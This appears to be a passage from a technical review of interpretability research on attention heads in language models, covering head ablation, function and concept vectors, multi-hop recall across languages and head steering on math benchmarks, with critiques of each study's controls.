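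Yang and colleagues then ablated these heads and injected their outputs, with random heads as a control each time. In Llama3-8B, ablating the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points but the share of valid labels by only about 10.

Injection gave different results. On classification prompts without examples, injecting the summed outputs of the task-recognition heads raised accuracy to roughly what the model achieves with examples, while injecting those of the task-learning heads helped much less. A set of heads can therefore be necessary for accuracy even if injecting its average output helps little. Yang and colleagues explain that a model that doesn't recognise the possible labels gains little from help in choosing between them. Averaging may also contribute,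 because most of a head's response to a particular review is lost when its outputs are summed over many reviews. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed labels, the task-learning heads provided the better vector.

### Removing function-vector heads and induction heads

An older explanation attributes in-context learning to induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token after it, and makes that token more likely to come next. If "Mr Darcy" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head at a later "Mr" makes "Darcy" more likely to come next. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested both explanations by ablating heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

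To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens, repeated once in the same order. A head scores highly if, at each token of the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. They found function-vector heads with Todd and colleagues' patching score, and kept the tasks used to find heads separate from the 19 used to measure accuracy.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are related, since a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than about 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads with high function-vector scores.

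In the first round of mean ablations, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy on ten-example prompts more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads lowered it more. Yin and Steinhardt then accounted for the overlap between the groups by removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and removing function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it greatly. In the smallest model, removing either group had similar effects.

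This is good evidence that models need function-vector heads to learn from examples. But the result depends on the measure, so it doesn't show that induction heads are useless. Earlier work on induction heads measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, removing induction heads hurt models with at least 345 million parameters more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models.

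Ablation and injection also gave conflicting results in one model. When Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled examples, most models recovered most of their normal accuracy, but Pythia 2.8B did not. Removing its function-vector heads still hurt performance, so the model needed those heads even though adding their summed average outputs was not enough to restore its accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suspect this is because its heads are small.

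A model's reliance on each kind of head can also depend on its training. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard three-billion-parameter model with one that started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and one that runs the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads harmed learning from examples more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, but function-vector heads remained important in all three. Some of the grown model's induction heads were copies of heads that had formed early in training.

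Removing heads as a group can also hide their effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some heads that respond to the labels of the examples support the right answer, while others oppose it. In Pythia-410M, on one kind of rule, removing the supporting heads lowered the right answer's lead by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed the lead by almost nothing, so an experimenter who ran only the joint ablation would have concluded that none of these heads mattered.

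### Concept vectors and the limits of patching

Function vectors vary with the format of the prompt, whereas a head that represents a relation such as "opposite" should respond similarly to it in English, in French and in a multiple-choice quiz. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that in Llama 3.1, function vectors from multiple-choice antonym prompts resembled those from multiple-choice category prompts more than those from ordinary antonym prompts.

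They first checked whether the choice of prompts was the cause. They repeated the patching with antonym prompts in English, French and multiple-choice form together, but 89 of the top 100 heads stayed the same. They then selected heads without using the model's answer, by measuring how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scores highly if its outputs are more similar for prompts that share a relation than for prompts that don't, regardless of language and format. The best heads reached a correlation of 0.75 between output similarity and shared relation.

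Many of these heads had low patching scores. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that patching finds causal components but misses latent ones, which carry the relation whether or not it affects the next word. They compare a model with such heads to a student who knows the answer to an exam question but not the "abcd" format of the reply. In some cases the heads represented the right relation while the model answered incorrectly.

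Missing these heads is a flaw in patching only if they can influence the answer. Similarity between outputs doesn't show that they can, and neither does a probe. Opiełka and colleagues therefore summed the average outputs of the top three heads into a "concept vector" and tested whether it could steer the model. Their prompts mixed two tasks, for example "indoor: outdoor, noise: bruit, western: eastern, add: ajouter", so the next answer could be an antonym or a French translation.

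Adding the antonym concept vector made antonyms more likely. The function vector had the larger effect when both vectors came from English antonym prompts, but the concept vector did when both came from French prompts. This comparison somewhat favours concept vectors, because Opiełka and colleagues searched for the best layer at which to add them but added function vectors at the standard depth, one third of the way through the model. Concept vectors also needed to be scaled up to ten times their natural size.

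These findings have considerable limits. Concept vectors and function vectors both had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts. On prompts without examples, the 8B model's accuracy was 14% with concept vectors and 50% with function vectors, and the 70B model's was 2% and 58%. No head's correlation exceeded 0.16 for the relations "previous" and "next", although the 70B model correctly answered 98% of simple questions about the previous or next item in a list.

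In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extended the work to seven relations and four models, now including two Qwen models. The top 20 heads selected by the two methods still overlapped little, with at most 4 in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, they also patched between formats, for instance from a French prompt into a multiple-choice one, and none of the five highest-scoring heads was a concept head.

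Their example of the word "salty" shows how the vectors differ. On a mixed prompt, Llama 3.1 70B initially gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and was more likely to begin the French translation. The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added each antonym vector.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English antonyms | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
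| French antonyms | "su", the start of *sucré* ("sweet"), +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice antonyms | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Opiełka and colleagues think that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen a task already in the prompt. This would explain why patching misses the concept heads. Shuffling the examples removes the relation from the prompt, so the concept heads have nothing to strengthen. The steering experiment can still find them because there the task is present but too weak.

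The 2025 paper also concludes that models use concept vectors, but steering can't establish that, particularly at ten times the normal strength. The 2026 paper leaves open whether concept heads detect a relation that function-vector heads then carry out, or whether they are only a backup. Ablating the concept heads on mixed prompts would help settle this, because if a model relies on them to select between the tasks, ablating them should change which task it performs.

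### More examples, stronger signals

If a few heads carry the task information, extra examples could help by strengthening those heads' outputs or by involving more heads. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors for the individual examples. They obtained each example's vector by letting the last token attend only to that example and the question. In Gemma 2-2B, the weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the whole prompt's vector (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925) and produced most of that vector's effect on prompts without examples. The heads also attended more to examples that fit only one possible task.

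*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tracked individual heads in the same model as the number of examples grew. Each example is three arbitrary words in an ABA ("cup tree cup") or ABB ("cup tree tree") pattern, and the model has to complete a new one. On ABA, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten.

Earlier research on larger models had described a circuit for this task with three kinds of heads. Abstraction heads turn the words of each example into the variables A and B, symbolic induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the corresponding word. Wessel measured each head's influence by patching its output between prompts that differ in rule or answer and recording the change in logit difference.

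The same heads were already influential with one example, and their influence grew with more examples. The score of the main symbolic induction head on ABB rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten, and that of the main retrieval head rose from 1.3 to 7.0. Each time the number of examples increased, from one to two, four and then ten, at least four of the top five symbolic induction and retrieval heads stayed the same. Wessel used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the growth is not just a result of more right answers.

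The other models fit this account less well. Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, but in Qwen 3-4B only one symbolic induction head ranked in the top five at every number of examples. Averaged over both rules, that head's score rose from 2.20 with one example to 3.51 with two, then fell to 1.67 with ten, even though accuracy kept improving. Wessel suggests that the work may spread over more heads as the number of examples grows.

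Wessel copied head outputs from ten-example prompts into shorter ones to test whether the stronger signals would help a model given fewer examples. The table gives accuracy on ABA. In one condition, the ten-example prompt followed the same rule but had entirely different words.

| Model and target prompt | Unmodified | All three kinds of heads | Retrieval heads | Symbolic induction heads | Symbolic induction heads, different words | Random heads |
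|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, one example | 16.5% | 87.5% | 67.0% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, one example | 59.5% | 94.5% | 84.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B, one example | 27.0% | 95.5% | 86.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B, no examples | 1.0% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 31.0% | 23.0% | 0.5% |

The largest gains are hard to interpret because in those conditions the longer prompt ended with the same question as the shorter one, so the outputs copied from its retrieval heads may have contained the answer. Wessel argues that this can't be the whole explanation, since copying the retrieval heads alone works less well than copying all three kinds. The condition with different words is a cleaner test because the copied outputs can't contain the right word, only something about the rule. In Gemma, they still raised accuracy from 16.5% to 54%.

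Without examples, the prompt's two words don't determine whether the pattern is ABA or ABB, so the model's 1% is not a failure to use information it has. The patch supplies the missing rule, and the model then produced A or B after the same two words, depending on the rule in the ten-example prompt. With one example, the prompt already contains the rule, so the experiment comes closer to boosting a weak signal.

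Copying a head's output still differs from scaling it, because the copied output may differ in direction as well as size. An eightfold increase in a head's influence on the answer also doesn't mean that its output became eight times larger, since the output may have become more specific to the rule or later layers may have responded to it more strongly. Multiplying the heads' own outputs on one-example prompts would test whether the signal was merely too weak.

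Wessel scaled a function vector built from 29 influential heads in Gemma. Adding the vector at its natural size to ABA prompts without examples gave only 2% accuracy. Accuracy was 55% at 10 times that size and 86% at 25 times, but fell to 21.5% at 100 times. A random vector of the same length as the 25-fold one gave 0%. The vector's effect also depended on later heads. With the vector added at 25 times its natural size, ablating the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy on ABA from 86% to 65%, while accuracy on ABB stayed at 89%. Ablating the nine retrieval heads instead lowered accuracy to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB, because the model had the rule but could no longer retrieve the word the rule required.

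## Two-step questions in five languages: ablating and amplifying the same heads

Kim and colleagues ablated and amplified the same 70 heads in Llama 3.1 70B, using questions that take two steps to answer. Ablating the heads made the model's right answers much less probable. Doubling their output corrected up to 51.7% of one group of wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the model had the facts but gave these heads too little weight. The evidence that it had the facts is much better than the evidence that it gave the heads too little weight.

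### The bridge entity

A model asked for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country has to get from Laver to Australia and then from Australia to Canberra. Australia is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Kim and colleagues told the models to reply with only the answer, so the models couldn't write "Australia" first.

Kim and colleagues followed the design of *Hopping Too Late*, for which Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Kim and colleagues built a set of the same size in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each model and language, they kept a question only if the model answered both single steps correctly in that language (Laver's country and the capital of Australia). The model also had to fail two shortcut questions in all five languages. One leaves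 out Laver's name, and the other asks for "the capital of Rod Laver". A model that replies "Canberra" to either may be relying on a loose association.

Even on the questions that remained, Llama combined the two facts correctly only 30% to 35% of the time, depending on the language, and Qwen 2.5 72B only 25% to 41%. Newer models still get many two-step questions wrong. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. The models could recall every fact, but they answered only 37% to 64% of the questions correctly from memory, compared with 100% when the prompt supplied the facts. In a test by Redwood Research, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions correctly without writing anything out first.

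### How the researchers chose the heads

The first filter uses a score from Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*. Suppose a head's output is multiplied by m, so that m = 1 is the normal model. Close to that point,

loss(m) ≈ loss(1) + (m − 1) × slope

If the slope is −0.2, ablation (m = 0) should raise the loss by 0.2 and doubling (m = 2) should lower it by 0.2. Liu and colleagues count a text towards a head's score only if the slope for that text is negative. A high score therefore already predicts success in both tests, at least on the kind of question used to compute it.

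Kim and colleagues computed the score on three kinds of question and combined the results:

score = z(first step) + z(both steps) − z(second step)

z is the number of standard deviations by which a head exceeds the average head. The second-step question ("What is the capital of Australia?") already contains the bridge (Australia), so a head that carries the bridge should matter only for the other two questions.

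The formula also admits heads unrelated to bridges. A head with a z of 3 on all three questions scores 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, the same as a head with 1.5 on the first two and 0 on the last. A check by Kim and colleagues suggests that such heads are common. Ranking heads by the two-step term alone gave almost the same order as the full score (a correlation of 0.96), as would happen if heads mattered about equally for the first and second steps, so that those two terms nearly cancelled. Kim and colleagues reply that the extra terms still shorten the list, from 305 candidates to 191 in Llama.

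Kim and colleagues call those 191 heads general because they ranked in the top 10% in all five languages. In Qwen, a cutoff of 13% gave 175 general heads. From the remaining heads, they took the top 4% in each language as language-specific candidates. They then mean-ablated the candidates of both kinds one at a time and kept only those whose ablation raised the error on the right answer. This left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen.

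The language-specific heads had to pass one more check, using a method from *Patchscopes* (2024). The researchers take the model's internal state while it processes the Laver question and insert it at the "x" in a prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung and then "x". If the model then describes Australia, the state contained the bridge.

This is weak evidence about a head, because the inserted state belongs to the whole layer. A head also needed only one success in several trials to pass. In one trial counted as a success, the bridge was Microsoft, and the model wrote about a Samsung computer that runs Microsoft's Windows. Requiring three successes cut Llama's Korean heads from 8 to 1 and its Chinese and Spanish heads to none, although Qwen kept 49 of its 87 Korean heads. The general heads, which produced the largest effects, were not checked this way.

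Kim and colleagues infer that each language has its own circuit because they found almost no overlap between the heads for different languages, but they had first excluded the heads that ranked highly in all five languages. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues excluded no heads and found that four languages shared 70% of the ten most important heads in a smaller Qwen model.

### Ablation on right answers

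Kim and colleagues then ablated all the heads in each set at once, on 100 questions per language that the model had answered correctly. The error is the negative log-probability of the right answer, in nats. The figures for random heads are averages over 20 sets of the same size from the same layers.

| Model | Language | Normal error | Increase, general heads | Increase, random heads | Ratio | Increase, language-specific heads | Increase, random heads |
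|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Korean | 0.72 | 2.07 | 0.053 | 39 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Llama | Chinese | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.048 | 41 | 0.08 | 0.010 |
| Llama | Japanese | 0.70 | 1.68 | 0.040 | 42 | 0.33 | 0.031 |
| Llama | Spanish | 0.85 | 1.87 | 0.042 | 45 | 0.13 | 0.011 |
| Qwen | Korean | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.014 | 83 | 0.65 | 0.017 |
| Qwen | Chinese | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.020 | 52 | 0.93 | 0.012 |
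| Qwen | Japanese | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.012 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| Qwen | Spanish | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.009 | 89 | 0.54 | −0.005 |

The increase of 2.07 nats in Korean is large, lowering the typical probability of the right answer from about 49% to 6%. The ratios are less informative because their denominators are close to zero. The highest ratio, 89, comes from the smallest increase in the general column, and the lowest, 39, comes from the largest.

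The comparison with random heads is also uneven, because each general head was chosen because ablating it alone had raised the error, while the random heads were not selected this way. Some gap between the two groups was therefore almost certain, though probably not one this large.

The models clearly depend on these heads, but perhaps not specifically for connecting two facts. Liu and colleagues ablated heads that scored highly in every language they tested, and the average quality score of Llama-3.2-3B's summaries fell from 66.3 to 49.6. When they ablated random heads instead, the score was 66.8. Kim and colleagues chose their general set in much the same way, but they report ablation results only for two-step questions. Repeating the ablation on single-step questions would show how much of the damage is general.

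### Amplification on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues next multiplied the heads' outputs by 1.25, 1.5 or 2 on questions that the model had answered wrongly. They amplified the language-specific heads on all of these questions, but the general heads only on those that the model had answered correctly in English. Each cell gives the percentages corrected at the three factors, in that order.

| Model | Language | Language-specific heads, all wrong answers | General heads, wrong answers that were right in English |
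|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Korean | 2.0 / 3.5 / 6.1 | 22.2 / 30.4 / 41.0 |
| Llama | Chinese | 2.6 / 4.8 / 8.6 | 25.0 / 35.6 / 51.5 |
| Llama | Japanese | 3.5 / 5.9 / 10.1 | 22.9 / 37.9 / 51.7 |
| Llama | Spanish | 1.4 / 2.9 / 4.8 | 29.2 / 36.8 / 36.9 |
| Qwen | Korean | 7.8 / 12.3 / 17.2 | 15.6 / 20.1 / 23.0 |
| Qwen | Chinese | 3.6 / 5.5 / 8.1 | 17.7 / 24.1 / 31.7 |
| Qwen | Japanese | 3.5 / 5.7 / 7.9 | 5.7 / 8.1 / 12.0 |
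| Qwen | Spanish | 6.8 / 10.9 / 14.7 | 26.9 / 34.5 / 34.8 |

The two columns aren't comparable because they involve different heads and different questions. The 51.7% applies to 420 questions, about 9% of those Llama got wrong in Japanese. These are probably among the easier ones, since the model could already answer them in English. Qwen's Chinese figure of 31.7% is based on only 79 questions.

### Starting from zero

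Kim and colleagues chose these questions because the model had answered them incorrectly, so accuracy started at zero and could not fall. Suppose a random disturbance corrects 5 of 50 wrong answers and makes 5 of 50 right answers wrong. Overall accuracy stays the same, but an experimenter who looks only at the answers that were initially wrong sees 10% of them corrected.

Amplifying random heads shows how large this effect might be. It corrected an average of 10.2% of the questions in the right-hand column for Llama and 5.4% for Qwen. Doubling the general heads corrected an average of 45.3% and 25.3%, so most of the improvement depends on which heads the researchers chose. The advantage is smaller for the language-specific heads, at between 2.1 and 4.9 times the random figure. Removing random heads can also correct answers, as in *When Context Changes* (2026), where it fixed 8.7% of a small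 model's errors in reporting the latest of several values.

But an average over random sets can hide a lot of variation. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) redirected the attention of 100 heads in speech models so that the models would describe a chosen speaker. In one model, accuracy varied by 64 percentage points across five random sets of heads from the same layers. Kim and colleagues used 20 sets, which makes their averages more reliable, but the spread would show whether any random set came close to the chosen heads.

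Amplification also made some right answers wrong. When Kim and colleagues doubled the general heads on questions that the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% in Llama and 87.3% in Qwen. On a balanced set of 200 right and 200 wrong answers, Llama gained 90 correct answers and lost 22, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 67%. Qwen gained 57 and lost 24, which raised its accuracy to 58.3%. This is the best evidence that amplification does more than change answers at random, although amplifying random heads on the same set for comparison would make it stronger.

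If those rates held elsewhere, doubling the heads on every question would start to do net harm once Llama was right about 80% of the time, or Qwen about 70%. The best factor can also differ from the one that corrects the most errors. In Spanish, a higher factor corrected more of Llama's wrong answers, but accuracy on the balanced questions was 66% at a factor of 1.25 and only 57% at 2. (With 100 balanced questions per language, this is a difference of nine answers.)

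Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, show why it matters to count both the answers an intervention fixes and those it breaks. They trained a three-million-parameter model to solve number puzzles and steered its attention heads towards correct reasoning. One of the best settings fixed 5 of 256 answers and broke 4 others. If they had tested only the puzzles the model got wrong, they would have missed the 4 new errors.

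Kim and colleagues also used MMLU, a general knowledge test, to check whether amplification harmed the model's general performance. No set of amplified heads changed the score by more than 2.1 points. But they used only 194 questions, so 2.1 points is four questions, and a modest loss could easily have gone undetected. The questions were all in English, although the amplification was meant for other languages.

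### Under-weighted routing or something else

Kim and colleagues attribute the corrected failures to "an under-weighted routing circuit rather than missing knowledge". The filter alone supports the claim that the knowledge wasn't missing, because the model had answered both single steps correctly in the same language. Amplifying the heads also can't add a fact that the model lacks.

It is less clear that the heads' signal was too weak. Kim and colleagues compared the length of the general heads' output vectors on questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong, and found a difference of only about 1%. They acknowledge that the signal is therefore no weaker when the model fails, and that the vectors may instead point in the wrong direction.

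Some versions of their explanation are compatible with equal lengths. An output of length 10 might include 3 units that favour Canberra on a successful question and only 1 on a failed one, with other content making up the difference. Or the useful part might be the same on both questions, while other components push harder towards a wrong answer on the failed one. Doubling the heads' output could help in either case, but the useful signal would be weak only in the first.

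Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge appears too late for the remaining layers to retrieve the second fact. They could read it from Llama 3 70B's internal state in 57% of failed questions and 63% of successful ones, but it tended to appear in later layers when the model failed. To test their explanation, they copied the state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it more layers to work with. This corrected 32% to 66% of failed questions across six models, without strengthening any head. These figures also start from zero, since only failed questions were included, and they count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked.

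Sun and colleagues think that the heads retrieve the wrong information. For example, one head leads the model to the United States when a question about the actress Anna Faris is in English, but to Canada when it is in Italian. Doubling such a head would presumably make the error worse. They fine-tuned the 40 most important heads on Japanese examples, which raised average accuracy over eight languages by 3.30 points. But fine-tuning the 100 least important heads raised it by 2.24 points, so about two thirds of the gain was possible without fine-tuning the heads they think are at fault.

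The model may also fail after it has found the answer. *PolyFact* (2026) describes cases where the right answer ranks highly in English in the later layers, but the model doesn't convert it into the language of the question. This kind of failure is less likely here because Kim and colleagues' filter required the model to give the same final answer in the same language when asked about the second step alone.

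To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to compare the direction of the heads' outputs on successful and failed questions, and check whether the right bridge is present when the model fails. Kim and colleagues propose both as future work.

### Heads this design could not find

The two tests used different questions, so the heads as a set are necessary on some questions, and amplifying them is enough to improve performance on others. The researchers could have used the same questions for both tests by measuring log-probability in each, as Huang did for ablation.

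The ablation filter also discarded any head whose removal didn't hurt the model's correct answers, including 121 of Llama's 191 general candidates, before amplification began. Some of these heads may be redundant on questions the model gets right but useful on those it gets wrong. Amplifying them on the wrong answers would show whether the filter selected the most helpful heads or only the ones the model already relied on.

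## Mathematics: steering eight heads so that a model works out the answer

When prompted to answer directly, Llama-3.1-8B solves 66.8% of the school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Dutta and colleagues raised this to 83.7% by steering eight of the model's 1,024 attention heads. But the steered model no longer answered directly. In the examples they give, it began with "To" and wrote a few lines of working first. The heads may therefore prompt the model to write out its working without doing any of the mathematics themselves.

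### How COMPASS chooses the heads

Their method, COMPASS, uses the same formula as the original truthfulness steering, a_h + α σ_h θ_h, but obtains the direction θ_h and chooses the heads in new ways.

They first ran the model on training problems with a prompt that asked for an answer and no explanation. They graded the answers and recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For GSM8K, they kept 800 problems that the model got right and 800 that it got wrong. A head's "correctness direction" θ_h is the difference between its mean outputs on these two groups.

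Every head has such a direction, including heads with no influence on the answer. Dutta and colleagues therefore ranked heads by their effect on the first word that the model writes. For each token t, they computed Δp(t), the share of right answers that begin with t minus the share of wrong answers that do. A head's score is

s_h = Σ_t Δp(t) × [u_t · (W_O σ_h θ_h)]

where u_t is the vector that the model's last step uses to score token t, and W_O σ_h θ_h is what steering adds to the residual stream for each unit of α. A head scores highly if steering it favours words that tend to open right answers.

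Suppose "To" opens 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while a dollar sign opens 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Then Δp is 0.4 for "To" and −0.4 for the dollar sign. If steering a head raises the score of "To" by 0.03 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.02, the head's total is 0.4 × 0.03 + (−0.4) × (−0.02) = 0.02. If steering another head raises both scores by 0.03, its total is zero, even if a probe can perfectly predict from that head's output whether the answer is right.

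The score ignores how later layers change the added vector, so it isn't a fair way to compare heads at very different depths. Dutta and colleagues therefore summed the positive scores in each layer, and found that the sums were near zero for about the first two thirds of the network and rose sharply in the last few layers. They tried several bands of late layers at several steering strengths on 300 separate problems, kept the best combination, and steered the eight highest-scoring heads in that band. The band they show is the last layer alone for Llama and the last two layers for Qwen3-4B.

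This is weak evidence that the useful heads are all near the end of the model. The score counts only direct effects on the output, which favours late layers, and every band tested included the last layer. The steering is also very strong, with α at about 16 for Llama and 26 for Qwen. The original truthfulness steering used 15, which already pushed heads far outside their normal range.

### Results on three models

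The table compares COMPASS with two other ways of steering. One selects the eight heads from which a probe most accurately predicts correctness, and steers them in the same kind of direction as COMPASS. The other, Fractional Reasoning, changes every layer, using the difference between the model's internal states on step-by-step prompts and on direct ones. SVAMP contains one-step arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 contains harder problems from algebra to precalculus. The numbers in brackets are average answer lengths in tokens.

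| Model and test | Unsteered | Heads chosen by probe | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% (93) | 73.8% (132) | 79.9% (214) | 83.7% (143) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0% (48) | 68.7% (45) | 81.0% (119) | 85.7% (81) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% (345) | 23.6% (409) | 42.2% (524) | 45.2% (515) |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% (68) | 71.9% (45) | 88.3% (220) | 89.8% (138) |
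| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0% (22) | 44.3% (78) | 89.3% (118) | 90.7% (68) |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% (250) | 30.6% (56) | 77.8% (561) | 77.8% (404) |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4% (67) | 22.3% (52) | 65.4% (55) | 88.0% (140) |
| Gemma 4 12B, SVAMP | 74.7% (3) | 64.0% (46) | 85.6% (7) | 79.3% (51) |
| Gemma 4 12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% (347) | 30.3% (872) | 72.7% (371) | 79.8% (366) |

COMPASS improved on the unsteered model in all nine cases, while steering the heads chosen by probe lowered accuracy in eight. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where steering will help. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the heads chosen by probe could come from any layer. Even the weakest push that Dutta and colleagues tried was eight standard deviations, and a push that large has more chance to do damage if many layers follow it.

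The settings also worked on new problems. With the heads, directions and strength from GSM8K, accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of 9,233 altered GSM8K problems, rose from 60.4% to 71.1% in Llama and from 65.6% to 80.4% in Qwen. With the settings from MATH, Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 49.1% on HARP, a harder set of 4,780 problems from American competitions. Llama's rose only from 21.5% to 22.7%, although its answers roughly doubled in length, from 366 to 750 tokens.

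### Random heads, fewer heads and the reverse direction

Dutta and colleagues ran their main controls on Llama and MATH-500, with eight heads and the same strength each time.

| Heads | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 40.8% |
| chosen by COMPASS | correctness | 45.0% |
| random, from the same band | correctness | 41.1% |
| chosen by COMPASS | random | 39.7% |

Llama scores 3.9 points higher on MATH-500 (about 20 of 500 problems) with the chosen heads steered than with random heads steered, but this is the benchmark where steering helps Llama least. The unsteered score is also lower in this control than in the main results (40.8% against 42.4%), which makes the gain look larger. GSM8K, where steering adds about 17 points, would have been a much better benchmark for this control.

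The control also has the flaw that Wang and Veitch noticed in the truthfulness experiment. It tests the vectors as much as the heads, because Dutta and colleagues chose heads whose directions push the first word the right way. They did not optimise the vectors. In the truthfulness experiment, random heads often matched the chosen ones after optimisation.

Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.7% with eight steered heads to 81.9% with four, 80.4% with two and 75.1% with one. Accuracy without steering was 65.0%, so steering one head gave more than half of the gain from steering eight. The steering strength α stayed the same, so using fewer heads also reduced the total steering applied. A single head might do better with a higher α.

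Steering in the reverse direction reduced accuracy much more than steering in a random direction. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 65.0% without steering to 46.8%, and Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 53.8% to 28.0%.

The tests that Dutta and colleagues call ablations remove or replace parts of the method. None removes a head's own output, so they don't show that the model needs these heads for mathematics, or even that it normally uses them to decide whether to write out its working. Mean-ablating the eight heads while the model answers a step-by-step prompt would test both.

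### Switching on a way of answering

In one problem, half of a group of 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half give 2 kg. The unsteered Llama answers 15 kg. The steered model writes that it needs to find the milk from each half, gets 15 kg and 30 kg, and adds them to get 45 kg. Each step is easy for the model, and it only had to write them down.

*Chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks a model to write intermediate steps or shows it examples that do, has the same effect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) points out that writing steps lets a model spend more computation on problems that need it. Llama scored 83.4% on GSM8K with such a prompt and 83.7% with steering. But Gemma scored 96.1% with the prompt and 88.0% with steering. Steering gave shorter answers. For example, Qwen used 68 tokens on SVAMP instead of 224.

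Dutta and colleagues emphasise that COMPASS receives only labels for right and wrong answers, never examples of reasoning. But the labels may still carry information about reasoning. Llama's prompt ends with "Give me the answer directly", and Qwen's forbids working, yet their unsteered answers on MATH-500 average 345 and 250 tokens, so the models evidently write out some working. If they are right more often when they do, the correctness direction will partly point from answering at once towards working the problem out. This would explain why "To" tends to open right answers, and why the reverse direction, which would suppress the working, is so harmful.

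The position of Llama's heads is even better evidence. Anything steering adds in the last layer passes through one MLP block and then affects the scores for the next word. It can't reach later positions directly, because heads in that layer read from the layer's input, which steering leaves unchanged. So when the band is the last layer alone, steering can help with later steps only by changing which words the model writes. The unmodified earlier layers still have to work out that half of 30 is 15. Dutta and colleagues present COMPASS as a way to find where reasoning "lives" in a model, but in Llama it seems to have found a place where steering can start the reasoning.

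In a related experiment, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream after the last layer. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 14.3% to 29.4%. The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

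In Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Dutta and colleagues also used, the trained vector helped less and mostly raised the probability of the word "Step". Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved accuracy, and it helped more than the vector when the model always chose the most probable next word, possibly because the vector kept interfering after the first word.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) had already found that models often write a correct step-by-step solution if they start with one of their less probable first words. The models can therefore do the reasoning without steering or a special prompt, but their usual first word leads them to give a wrong answer without working through the steps.

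Some Fractional Reasoning results fit this explanation less well. On SVAMP, it raised Gemma's accuracy from 74.7% to 85.6%, although the average answer grew only from 3 tokens to 7, which leaves almost no room for working. On GSM8K, it raised Gemma's accuracy by 16 points while the answers became shorter. Steering can therefore sometimes help without making the model write more. Since Fractional Reasoning changes every layer, it may affect calculations that steering in the last layer can't.

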